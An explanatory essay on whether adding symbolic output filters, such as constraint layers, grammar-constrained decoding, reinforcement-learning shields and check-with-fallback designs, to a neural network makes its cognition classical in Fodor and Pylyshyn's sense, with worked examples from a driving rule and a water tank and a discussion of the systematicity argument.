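# Whether symbolic filters on a neural network's output make its cognition classical

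## What would it mean for a filtered neural network to think classically?

A neural network learns its task from examples, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that its outputs will follow every rule its users care about. Engineers therefore often add an output filter, a symbolic component that compares the network's outputs with rules in a formal language, such as logic or a grammar, and restricts, repairs or replaces the outputs that break them. The combination is one kind of neurosymbolic AI. It bears on an old dispute in cognitive science between the view its defenders call classical, that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like structures, and the view that thinking is activity spreading through a network. A filtered network combines elements of both, and it isn't obvious where in the dispute it belongs.

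Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use a driving example that is small enough to follow in full. A network receives an image of the road and predicts three yes-or-no variables: whether the traffic light is green, whether the road is clear, and whether the car goes forward. The rule is (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward, where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "if … then". Three such variables allow eight combinations, and the rule excludes exactly one of them: green, clear, and not forward. Without the rule, the network may give that combination some probability. The filter sets this probability to zero and scales up the other seven until they sum to one again. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the network gives 0.2 to the forbidden combination and 0.6 to "green, clear, forward". After filtering, the forbidden combination has 0 and "green, clear, forward"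 has 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. (Bortolotti and colleagues put the rule into English as saying that the car *can* move forward, but the formula is stricter than that. A car that waits at a green light on a clear road breaks it, and the filter enforces the formula.)

In the simplest case, the engineers attach the rule after they finish training the network. Attaching it changes none of the network's weights, and a given image still produces the same internal activity and initial prediction. The rule changes only what reaches the car's controls. One could say that the system now knows that a green light and a clear road mean go. One could about as easily say that it knows nothing new, and that a checker on its output catches one kind of mistake. Choosing between these descriptions requires a definite account of what it is to think in accordance with a rule of logic, rather than merely to end up in agreement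 with one.

### Networks and structured expressions

The account at issue comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who attacked the idea that the mind is a connectionist network in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit typically sums the activity arriving along its inputs and changes its state accordingly. The weight on a connection determines how strongly one unit affects another. The weights are also the network's only memory, and learning means adjusting them in response to feedback. Today's neural networks are far larger and have more elaborate wiring, but they too compute by passing activation through learned weights, and they are now the main example of connectionist networks.

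Both sides of the 1988 dispute accepted that such a system has representations, meaning states that stand for something in the world. A competent driving network, for example, presumably encodes the colour of the light in some pattern of its activity. The two sides disagreed about what kind of thing these representations are. Connectionists often called their processing subsymbolic, meaning that it runs over numerical activation patterns whose elements are finer than ordinary concepts. The concept of a cup might correspond to a pattern over many small features, such as having a handle. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist whom Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, said that where a symbolic theory typically uses a single symbol, a subsymbolic theory uses a large number of subsymbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that subsymbolic states still have meanings, so this only makes the representations finer-grained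 and doesn't settle whether they have the kind of structure that sentences have.

On the classical picture, a thinker has a "language of thought", an inner system of expressions that combine the way words combine into sentences, and thinking consists of transforming some of these expressions into others. The model for this is the general idea behind the digital computer, which is that a machine can store strings of symbols and rewrite them according to their form.

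### The two conditions

Fodor and Pylyshyn lay down two conditions that a classical architecture has to meet, one on its representations and one on its processes.

The representations must have constituent structure. Some are atomic, and others are complex, with simpler meaningful representations as their parts. The meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. For example, "A and B" contains "A", just as a sentence contains a clause.

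The processes must be sensitive to that structure, meaning that an operation applies to a representation because of its form, whatever its content. The standard example is inferring P from anything of the form "P and Q".

Fodor and Pylyshyn show why the two conditions matter by comparing two toy machines. The first has a tape on which expressions such as "A", "B", "A&B" and "C&D" appear, and it is built to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape. So "A&B" leads to "A", and "C&D" leads to "C". The much longer "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)", where ∨ means "or", leads to "(A∨B∨C)" without any addition to the machine. The second machine is a network in which a node labeled "A&B" is connected to a node labeled "A", so that exciting the first node excites the second. This machine also gets from A&B to A, so an observer who watched only that inference could not tell the two machines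 apart.

The machine and the network have little in common internally. The expression "A&B" on the tape has "A" as a literal part, and the machine's next move depends on "A" being in that position. The node labeled "A&B" just happens to excite another node, and no part of it means A. A link from a "C&D" node to a "C" node would be separate wiring that the network might or might not have.

The labels on a diagram of the network don't affect how it operates, even though "A&B" looks just as complex there as it does on the tape. If someone swaps the labels, the network goes through the same states as before, whereas if someone changes the symbols on the tape, the tape machine does something different. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a designer may consult the labels when deciding how to wire the network, so the labels can influence how the machine is built, but not how it reasons once it is running.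 In the driving case, the words "green", "clear" and "forward" are labels in this sense for the network. Engineers chose them as names for three outputs, and other names would leave the network's arithmetic unchanged.

Spreading each representation over many units, as a modern network does, doesn't make its cognition classical either. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that having parts is not the same as having constituents. A constituent has its own meaning and is literally part of the larger representation, as "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". "Has a handle" may belong to the definition of a cup, but it isn't part of the symbol "cup" in that way.

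Fodor and Pylyshyn also require that the structure of a classical system's expressions cause what the system does. A machine that contained well-formed expressions but ran without regard to their form would not count as classical. The expressions that the machine transforms must be explicit, but its rules need not be. The tape machine's rule for P&Q is built into the way the machine works rather than written on its tape, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a classical machine can have its whole program wired in like this. So writing out (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward as a formula and installing it in a car does not by itself settle whether anything in the car is classical.

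### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for a classical architecture because it could explain what they call systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. Native English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, and the same seems to hold of thinking it. Someone who learned a language by memorising an enormous phrase book, by contrast, could know one entry and not the next. If the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement, that would explain why people who can think one can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism offers no comparable explanation.

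That argument is still disputed. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that representations with parts don't guarantee systematicity either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern networks combine ideas and learn quickly in ways that once counted as strong evidence for symbolic minds. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) maintains that networks have not met the systematicity challenge.

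Goodale and Mascarenhas also stress that systematicity involves more than behaviour. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, which a logician would write aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored the four as a plain list would behave flawlessly, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four rather than, say, only three. The pattern makes sense if the sentences are built from the parts a, b and R. Perfect outputs can therefore leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question unanswered.

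### Levels of description

The answer also depends on the level of description. One can describe a computer as currents in circuits or as a program that sorts names, and both descriptions are true of the same machine. The circuits implement the program, meaning that they are the lower-level machinery that carries out the process it describes. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims concern the cognitive level, where the states of a system represent the world. They did not object to the idea that the brain is a connectionist network at a lower level, because a network can implement a classical machine just as circuits can. A classical machine can also implement a network. Today's neural networks mostly run as programs on conventional digital computers, which manipulate structured symbols, but hardly anyone would infer that the networks think in structured symbols. The driving system would therefore think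 classically only if the symbols were among the representations it thinks with, and not just in code somewhere in its machinery.

### Three claims about a filtered network

"The network now reasons logically" can mean at least three different things.

Thinking classically can mean producing outputs that obey rules. This is a claim about behaviour, and it is true of the driving system by construction, because the filter gives the forbidden combination zero probability. But a network trained well enough never to produce that combination would also obey the rule, and so would a lookup table that listed a permitted output for every image.

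It can also mean that the system contains an identifiable symbolic component. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is neurosymbolic because its leaked source code centres on a 3,167-line component made up largely of nested IF-THEN conditions, with 486 branch points. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Thanapalasingam, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include language models that call external tools. Both authors make claims about what engineers have built, without saying that the resulting system has a classical mind in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

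On the strongest reading, the system's cognition is classical, meaning that the representations it thinks with have constituent structure and the processes that take it from one thought to the next depend on that structure. Rule-obeying outputs don't establish this, as the list of four sentences shows. Neither does a symbolic component, unless it has the right place in the system's thinking. A network might also implement a classical architecture without a separate symbolic component, and a classical thinker can break rules. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, human minds are classical, yet people sometimes sit at green lights. They say classical theory was never meant to portray human thought as supremely logical.

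### The answers on offer

One answer is that the network and its filter, taken together, think classically. The car's driving system includes both. The filter holds a formula, the arrangement of the formula's parts determines which combination it excludes, and the exclusion affects what the car does. So the whole system contains structure that affects its behavior, even if the network alone does not. Marcus similarly judges Claude Code by everything in the product, though he concludes only that it is "neurosymbolic".

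The opposite answer is that only the filter at the network's output is symbolic. The network still interprets the road as it did before the filter was added, and the filter acts only on the result. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) provide a premise for this view in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They write that an explanation drawn from an explicit symbolic component is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not by itself show how the neural component produced its symbols. Someone who locates cognition in the neural component will conclude that the filter constrains the results of cognition but takes no part in it.

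Another answer is that it depends on how the network and the filter interact. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025) describes systems that run a language model and a symbolic algorithm one after the other. Data passed between the two is silently reinterpreted, and nothing guarantees that a symbol keeps its meaning when it passes from the algorithm to the language model. On this view, a filter that removes one combination at the last step and sends nothing back differs from a filter whose corrections feed into the network's next computation, or one that was in place while the network was learning its weights.

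## How do symbolic filters act on a network's output?

Some filters only remove options, and others can replace the network's answer with one from another source. Engineers use four main designs. Constraint layers work on a fixed set of predictions, such as green, clear and forward in the driving example. Constrained decoding works on text as a language model generates it piece by piece. Shields work on the actions of a system that operates over time, and a check with a fallback lets a conventional program take over when the network's answer fails the check. None of them changes the trained network's weights while it runs, although engineers can also use rules during training, which does change the weights. In some designs, the filtered output affects the network's next input, so the filter can influence what the network computes later.

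### Constraint layers

A network that makes several yes-or-no predictions usually ends in a layer that turns its internal activity into one probability per prediction. A constraint layer takes the place of this last layer or sits on top of it. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, introduced the kind that the driving example uses. They treat any such network as having two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and a predictive layer turns those numbers into probabilities. The semantic probabilistic layer replaces only the predictive part, and it computes

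p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the image and y is one complete combination of predictions. The term q is the probability of that combination before the rules apply, and c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of q over all combinations that obey the rules. Multiplying by c sets the probability of every rule-breaking combination to zero, and dividing by Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

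Suppose the network outputs independent probabilities of 0.9 for green, 0.8 for clear and 0.6 for forward. The probability of each combination is then a product of three numbers.

| Light green | Road clear | Car goes forward | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.432 | 0.607 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.288 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.108 | 0.152 |
| yes | no | no | 0.072 | 0.101 |
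| no | yes | yes | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| no | yes | no | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| no | no | yes | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| no | no | no | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The forbidden combination had a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The other seven add up to 0.712, and the layer divides each of them by that total. The rows in which the car goes forward now add up to about 0.84, up from 0.6. The layer doesn't change the activations below it.

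The other two predictions also change. Green drops from 0.9 to 0.86 and clear from 0.8 to 0.72, although the system has no new information about the light or the road. They drop because the layer only removes a combination, and that combination had been counting towards green and clear too. The rule about green lights therefore doesn't work only from the light and the road to the car, as one might expect.

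In the final step, Bortolotti and colleagues pick the single most probable combination, so the filter can change what the car does only by changing which combination that is. Here it is "green, clear, forward" with or without the rule, so the filter changes the probabilities but not the decision. If the network had given forward a probability of only 0.4, the forbidden combination would have been the most probable, at 0.432. With that combination removed, "green, clear, forward" would be the most probable, at 0.288/0.568, or about 0.51, and the car would go instead of waiting.

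Listing every combination works for three variables but not for hundreds, since each extra variable doubles the list. Ahmed and colleagues avoid the list by compiling the rule into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications. The driving rule holds in three cases that don't overlap: the light isn't green; the light is green but the road isn't clear; or the light is green, the road is clear and the car goes forward. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication gives 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), which is 0.712 again. Compiling the rule doesn't always help, because the circuit itself grows exponentially for some rules, as Marra and colleagues point out.

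Ahmed and colleagues also describe a version that has no separate removal step. The network's numbers go into the compiled circuit as weights on its branches. The circuit has no branch for a forbidden combination, so "green, clear, not forward" never receives any probability. This version is harder to describe as a filter on an answer the network had already reached, because without the circuit there are only features and no answer.

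The layer was tested on maps from the video game Warcraft II, where a network had to predict the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 grid. With an ordinary last layer, the network got 97.7% of the individual labels right, but only 56.9% of its outputs were valid paths. With the semantic probabilistic layer, every output was a valid path, and the share that exactly matched the lowest-weight path rose from 55.0% to 78.2%. However, the network was trained with the layer in place, so filtering at the moment of use may not account for the whole gain.

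In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues instead correct the predictions one at a time. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) describe the method in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. Before the system runs, the engineers put the variables in a fixed order, and a compiler rewrites each rule so that it constrains whichever of its variables comes last. When the system runs, the layer goes through the variables in that order and adjusts any value that breaks a rule, given the values already settled.

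The order of the labels can change what the system does. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to green, 0.8 to clear and 0.4 to forward, and anything above 0.5 counts as true. If the order is green, clear, forward, the rule reads "if green and clear, then forward", so the layer raises forward and the car goes. If the order is green, forward, clear, the same rule becomes "if green and not forward, then not clear". The layer then leaves forward low and lowers clear, so the car stays still and the system's output represents the road as blocked. Although the two versions are logically equivalent, the engineer's choice of order determines whether the car moves.

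The compiler also has to make sure that the layer can't get stuck. A second rule might be that the car doesn't go forward if there is a pedestrian in front of it. If the layer had already settled on pedestrian, green and clear, forward could then be neither true nor false. The compiler therefore combines the two rules by resolution, a standard step in logic that cancels a statement against its negation. This gives a new rule, that pedestrian, green and clear can't all be true. If the layer handles pedestrian first, then green, then clear, it applies the new rule when it reaches clear and lowers that value, so forward still has a permitted value.

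Some newer layers choose the permitted output nearest to the network's own. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) keeps the fixed order and the derived rules, but changes each prediction only enough to put a permitted value on top. If the rules permit several values, it promotes the one the network ranked highest. In one example, a shape has to be yellow, and the network gives yellow 0.3, a second colour 0.5 and a third 0.2. The layer averages the two highest values and leaves a small gap between them, so yellow gets 0.405, the second colour gets 0.395 and the third stays at 0.2. A semantic probabilistic layer would have given yellow a probability of 1. Because CASPER's guarantee covers only the top value, a system that drew its answer at random from the corrected probabilities in this example would break the rule about 60% of the time. But the method can handle much larger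 problems. On 30 × 30 Warcraft grids it always produced valid paths, whereas the exact methods ran out of time and the approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) handles rules about quantities, including rules that apply only to certain inputs. Suppose a motor may run at a speed between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 8, because speeds in between make the machine shake, and the network outputs 3. The nearest permitted speed is 2. Pal and Li find it with a linear program, an efficient method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints. A linear program can only search a region without gaps, but simply joining the two ranges would count 3 as permitted. Before joining them, Pal and Li attach to each permitted speed its distance from the network's output, and the program minimises this value. The value is 1 for a speed of 2 and 2 for a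 speed of 5, so the points in between have values above 1 and the program returns 2. The exact version has to consider every way of picking one range per rule, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of active rules.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also attached a solver to a trained network to make its yes-or-no predictions follow the rules with as few changes as possible. This doesn't always determine which prediction to change. If the network predicts that the light is green, the road is clear and the car doesn't move forward, changing any one of these predictions gives a permitted combination. Even so, the solver did better on their artificial tasks than correction layers such as CCN+. The most accurate system on the yes-or-no tasks had no filter. It predicted the variables one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, and had learned from examples to almost never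 break the rules.

Engineers can add a constraint layer to a trained network or train the network with the layer in place. *PiShield*, by Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, provides software for either or both.

### Constrained decoding

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The system turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text, which becomes the network's input for the next step. Constrained decoding acts just before the system picks a token. A parser, which is a program that analyses text by the rules of a grammar, works out which tokens could come next in some valid text. The filter then applies a mask, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) formally defines as adding 0 to the score of each permitted token and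 minus infinity to the score of every other token. The other tokens then have a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to one.

Take a tiny grammar in which an expression is either x or two expressions joined by a plus sign inside a pair of brackets. Then x, (x+x) and ((x+x)+x) are all valid. The vocabulary has five tokens: the two brackets, the plus sign, x and a marker for the end of the text. If the model is on its way to writing (x+x), the mask works like this:

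| Text so far | Tokens the grammar permits next |
|---|---|
| nothing | ( or x |
| ( | ( or x |
| (x | + |
| (x+ | ( or x |
| (x+x | ) |
| (x+x) | end of text |

Suppose that after `(x` the network gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.7 and the plus sign 0.2. If the mask removes every token except the plus sign, the plus sign's probability rises to 1. A mask can only remove tokens, but when it leaves just one, it determines the output as completely as if the parser had written that token. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures the remaining freedom in bits. This freedom is zero where the grammar fixes the text, and it approaches the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size per token where there is no restriction.

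The mask applies after the network has finished its computation for the step. But the plus sign goes into the text, so the next input is `(x+`, whereas without the grammar it would probably have been `(x)`. This changes the network's activity from then on. A semantic probabilistic layer at the end of a driving network has no such effect within a single prediction.

The parser needs memory to find the permitted tokens. After `(x+x`, it must keep track of the open bracket. For deeper nesting it keeps a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) compute the whole mask from one check of this stack per step. On complex programming languages, this was up to 700 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

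Masking token by token gives different results from removing invalid outputs from the model's distribution over whole texts. The mask checks whether a valid continuation exists but, as *GrammarRL* (2026) points out, ignores how probable that continuation is under the model. Suppose the model starts with an opening bracket 60% of the time and with x 40% of the time, and completes a valid expression in 10% of cases after a bracket and 90% after x. The mask permits both tokens at the start, so 60% of outputs still begin with a bracket. If only the valid whole texts were kept, the bracket would account for 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and x for 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so about 86% of outputs would be a plain x. The semantic probabilistic layer does the equivalent of this second calculation. For long texts this is usually impractical, because the system would have to know how every possible beginning is likely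 to end.

If the parser is exact, any finished text will obey the grammar. However, the grammar does not ensure that the text will be finished, since a model could keep opening brackets forever without breaking the rules. It also does not ensure that a valid program does what its user wanted. *Decode-Time Grammars* says that its guarantees concern what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers".

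### Shields

A filter that looks only at the present moment can come too late for a system that acts over time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains why a shield has to plan ahead with the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper's shields are for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation.

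They work through the case of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the valve changes position it has to stay there for at least three seconds. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always" and X for "at the next second", one half of the valve rule is

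G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In English, if the valve is open now and closed at the next second, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. Under the other half of the rule, if the valve is closed now and open at the next second, it stays open for the two seconds after that.

A program first turns the rules into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed transitions between them. Its states track facts such as how long the valve has been closed. The engineers also supply a rough model of the tank as a second automaton, in which between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Combining the two gives a game with 602 states. On each turn the environment picks how the water level changes, within the limits of the model, and the agent picks whether the valve is open or closed. A state is safe only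 if the agent can avoid breaking the rules from there, whatever the environment picks. A standard algorithm finds the safe states by starting with every state that doesn't already break a rule, then repeatedly deleting those from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set, until none are left to delete.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules, though they don't state it. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, which would take a tank at 94 litres to 100. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until there are at least 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres with the valve closed.

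While the system is running, the shield tracks the current position in the game and looks up which actions lead to another safe position. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways of connecting it to the agent. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This version works on an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The replacement is an arbitrary safe action that the designers have fixed in advance, so it may be a poor one for saving energy. If the agent instead ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, which makes the outcome depend more on what the agent has learned.

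Neither kind of shield needs to alter a trained network. But like constrained decoding, a shield affects the network's later inputs. If the shield keeps the valve closed after the network selects "open", the next water level the network receives will be lower than if the valve had opened.

The shield depends on a model of the environment. In the game, any behaviour of the tank that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, so the shield offers no protection if a pipe bursts and 5 litres a second start to flow out. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for environments where engineers know only a range for each outcome's probability. Their shield ensures that the agent satisfies the temporal-logic rule with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst probabilities in those ranges. It also permits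 every policy (way of choosing actions) that meets this standard. Combined with sampling methods, the approach can also estimate the ranges from data.

### Checking with a fallback

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. To check a completed sudoku, one only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the original clues are still in place. Solving it may take a long search, which can grow exponentially with the size of the grid. A check with a fallback uses this difference. The network produces a complete answer, and a symbolic program checks it. The system returns the answer unchanged if it passes; otherwise, a symbolic solver computes one from the problem statement. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar design, the Proposer-Verifier-Solver framework, in which a network produces candidate solutions and a symbolic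 component certifies them.

The network's share of the work can vary widely between two such systems, or within one. Kong and colleagues cite results for SATNet, a neural sudoku solver, which solved 98.3% of its test puzzles when these had 31 to 42 clues, like its training puzzles, but only 3.2% when they had 17 to 34. If a checker passed SATNet's failures to a symbolic solver, the solver would supply 1.7% of the answers on the first set and 96.8% on the second. A proper sudoku has only one solution, so a user would see the correct answer either way and couldn't tell from the grid whether the network or the solver had produced it.

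In NeurASP, another system that Kong and colleagues discuss, the network only reads the digits in a picture of the puzzle, and a solver always fills in the grid. This makes sense for sudoku, because a good solver needs only a few microseconds per puzzle but can't take a picture as input. Letting a network try first is more attractive for problems that take a solver a long time.

The fallback also requires that the symbols fully specify the problem. Sudoku clues determine the whole grid, but the driving rule permits seven combinations and doesn't determine which one fits the road ahead. If the network outputs "green, clear, not forward", a checker can reject it. A solver given only the rule can then supply a permitted combination, but it can't use the image to choose one.

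In all four designs, whether a filter can supply an output depends largely on when it acts. A filter that acts before the system has settled on an output only has to remove options, but one that acts afterwards needs a replacement for a bad output, unless the system is to do nothing.

| Filter | Where the symbolic operation occurs | Does it only remove outputs, or also supply them? | What happens in the network during use |
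|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint layer | In the last layer, or directly after it | A semantic probabilistic layer removes combinations and rescales the rest; CCN+, Casper and DisjunctiveNet also supply corrected values | The computation below the layer stays the same |
| Constrained decoding | Between the scores and the choice of each token | Only removes, though it may leave a single token | The current step stays the same; later steps take the permitted token as input |
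| Shield | Before the agent's choice (preemptive), or between the choice and the environment (post-posed) | A preemptive shield removes actions; a post-posed shield also supplies them | The weights stay the same; later inputs reflect the action that the shield let through or supplied |
| Check with fallback | After the complete answer | Supplies a whole answer when the network's answer fails | The computation stays the same |

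## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn demand, and can a filter supply it?

All four designs make a network's outputs more orderly, and Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that networks lack order. They allow that someone could choose to build only networks in which a node for "John loves the girl" comes with a node for "the girl loves John", but they object that a theory must also specify a mechanism that enforces this. A filter enforces rules, so it looks like a candidate. Whether it qualifies depends on what exactly it would have to enforce.

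### The argument from systematicity

The 1988 argument has six steps.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and abilities to think come in such clusters quite generally.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of how the mind works has to explain why there are no minds with one ability and not the other.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and mental processes operate on those parts, then whoever has the parts and the way of combining them can think both.
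4. If the two thoughts are separate nodes in a network, and the only relation between nodes is that some excite or inhibit others, then a mind could as easily have one of the thoughts as both.
5. A network can contain structured representations and processes that operate on the structure, but it then implements a classical architecture.
6. So connectionism either fails to explain the clusters or explains them by implementing a classical system. In neither case is it a rival to the classical account of cognition.

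Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, present the conclusion as a dilemma for Smolensky, who hoped to escape it with a special kind of activation pattern. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, was still defending the challenge two decades after Fodor and Pylyshyn's original paper, against critics who denied that thought is systematic and others who claimed not to understand what that meant.

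Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the available explanations and say only that there don't seem to be any others, so their argument isn't a proof. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, therefore reads it as an inference to the best explanation. The better explanation is the simpler one, with fewer ad hoc assumptions, which are supported only by the facts they are meant to explain.

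The evidence that thoughts come in clusters is mainly evidence about language. Someone who learned English from Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps with sentences, though they often do with vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing the phrase "deciduous conifer". Even if the phrase book contained every sentence the learner will ever need, the learner could still know any part of it without the rest.

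The argument from systematicity is harder to resist than an older one. The linguist Noam Chomsky famously argued that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reject the "in principle", because nobody ever understands more than finitely many, but systematicity already shows up in two short sentences about John and a girl.

Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim from language to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They also extend it to animals. If animals weren't systematic, they argue, it would be common to find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They would bet that this isn't common, apart from special cases such as a response to the shape of a predator.

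The two thoughts must share parts, and those parts must mean the same in both. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Idioms like this are the exception, and Fodor and Pylyshyn take "brown cow" as the normal case, in which each word contributes its usual meaning.

Aizawa suggests understanding the connection between the two thoughts counterfactually, so that the thinker would not be able to think that John loves Mary unless she could think that Mary loves John, and vice versa. This doesn't hold for every pair of similar thoughts. Someone with no concept of Mary could be able to think that John loves John but not that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. For Aizawa, the challenge is therefore to explain why thought is as systematic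 as it is, which is a fair thing to ask even if its systematicity turns out to be incomplete.

The argument also applies to reasoning. A thinker who can draw one inference of a given logical form can generally draw others of that form, a property called inferential coherence. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". In a network with a separate node for each premise, these two inferences depend on separate connections, so the network could draw either one without being able to draw the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe stranger minds that a network could model equally well. One draws such inferences from premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not from those with two, four or six, and another draws them only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

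### Why producing the right sentences isn't enough

A connectionist can't meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand just by building a network that produces the right sentences. In a language consisting of aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, for example, a plain list can produce all four sentences without explaining why they go together. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that a network can behave systematically, and even that a list may be the most efficient way to store such a small language.

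A list can hold any selection of the four sentences, which gives sixteen possible repertoires, including the empty one. A mind that builds its sentences from parts, by the rule that any name may stand on either side of R, has only four possible repertoires. With both names it has all four sentences, with only a it has aRa, with only b it has bRb, and if it lacks R or both names it has none. None of these repertoires includes aRb without bRa, so the hypothesis of shared parts predicts that everyone who has aRb also has bRa, which the hypothesis of a list only allows.

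Aizawa makes a similar comparison with a mind that has one unstructured symbol per thought, say ♥ for "John loves Mary" and ♣ for "Mary loves John". Losing ♥ need not affect ♣. But if the two thoughts are built from the same parts, someone who loses the concept of John loses both thoughts.

The philosopher Ned Block had made a parallel point about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that two people could have within a fixed time. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be far too long, but its replies would be as sensible as a person's. Block argued that it would still have no intelligence of its own, and that the intelligence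 in its replies would be the programmers'. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly count storing all of a function's input-output pairs as an inappropriate trick.

An output filter would not fix the problem with either list. If Block is right, his machine isn't intelligent, and a filter against nonsensical replies would change nothing because the machine never produces any. The list of four sentences doesn't explain why all four are on it. A filter that permits exactly aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb would pass the whole list and leave that unexplained.

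### Does systematicity have to be a law?

In the same paper, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin hold that people are systematic as a matter of natural law. They conclude that a theory of the mind has to show why the minds it describes must be systematic, not just that they can be.

Phillips (2007), *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, a review of Aizawa's book, illustrates the difference with a comparison. Suppose someone asks dozens of people how much money they are carrying, and every amount is a multiple of five cents. We would naturally infer that the smallest coin is worth five cents, in which case nobody could have been carrying seven. If there are also one-cent coins, the same amounts could still turn up, but only by luck. For Fodor and McLaughlin, a systematic network is like the case with one-cent coins, because its designer could have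 wired it to represent aRb without bRa and it would still have been a network. A classical machine, they think, is systematic because of the kind of machine it is.

Hadley rejects this contrast in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*. He argues that in one sense neither classical nor connectionist architectures are systematic by law, and that in the sense in which classical architectures are, at least some connectionist ones are too. Knowing only that a machine is classical, or only that it is a network, isn't enough to deduce that it is systematic. But this may follow from a classical machine's particular grammar or a network's particular wiring. Hadley also argues that the constituents of a representation can have causal effects in both kinds of architecture.

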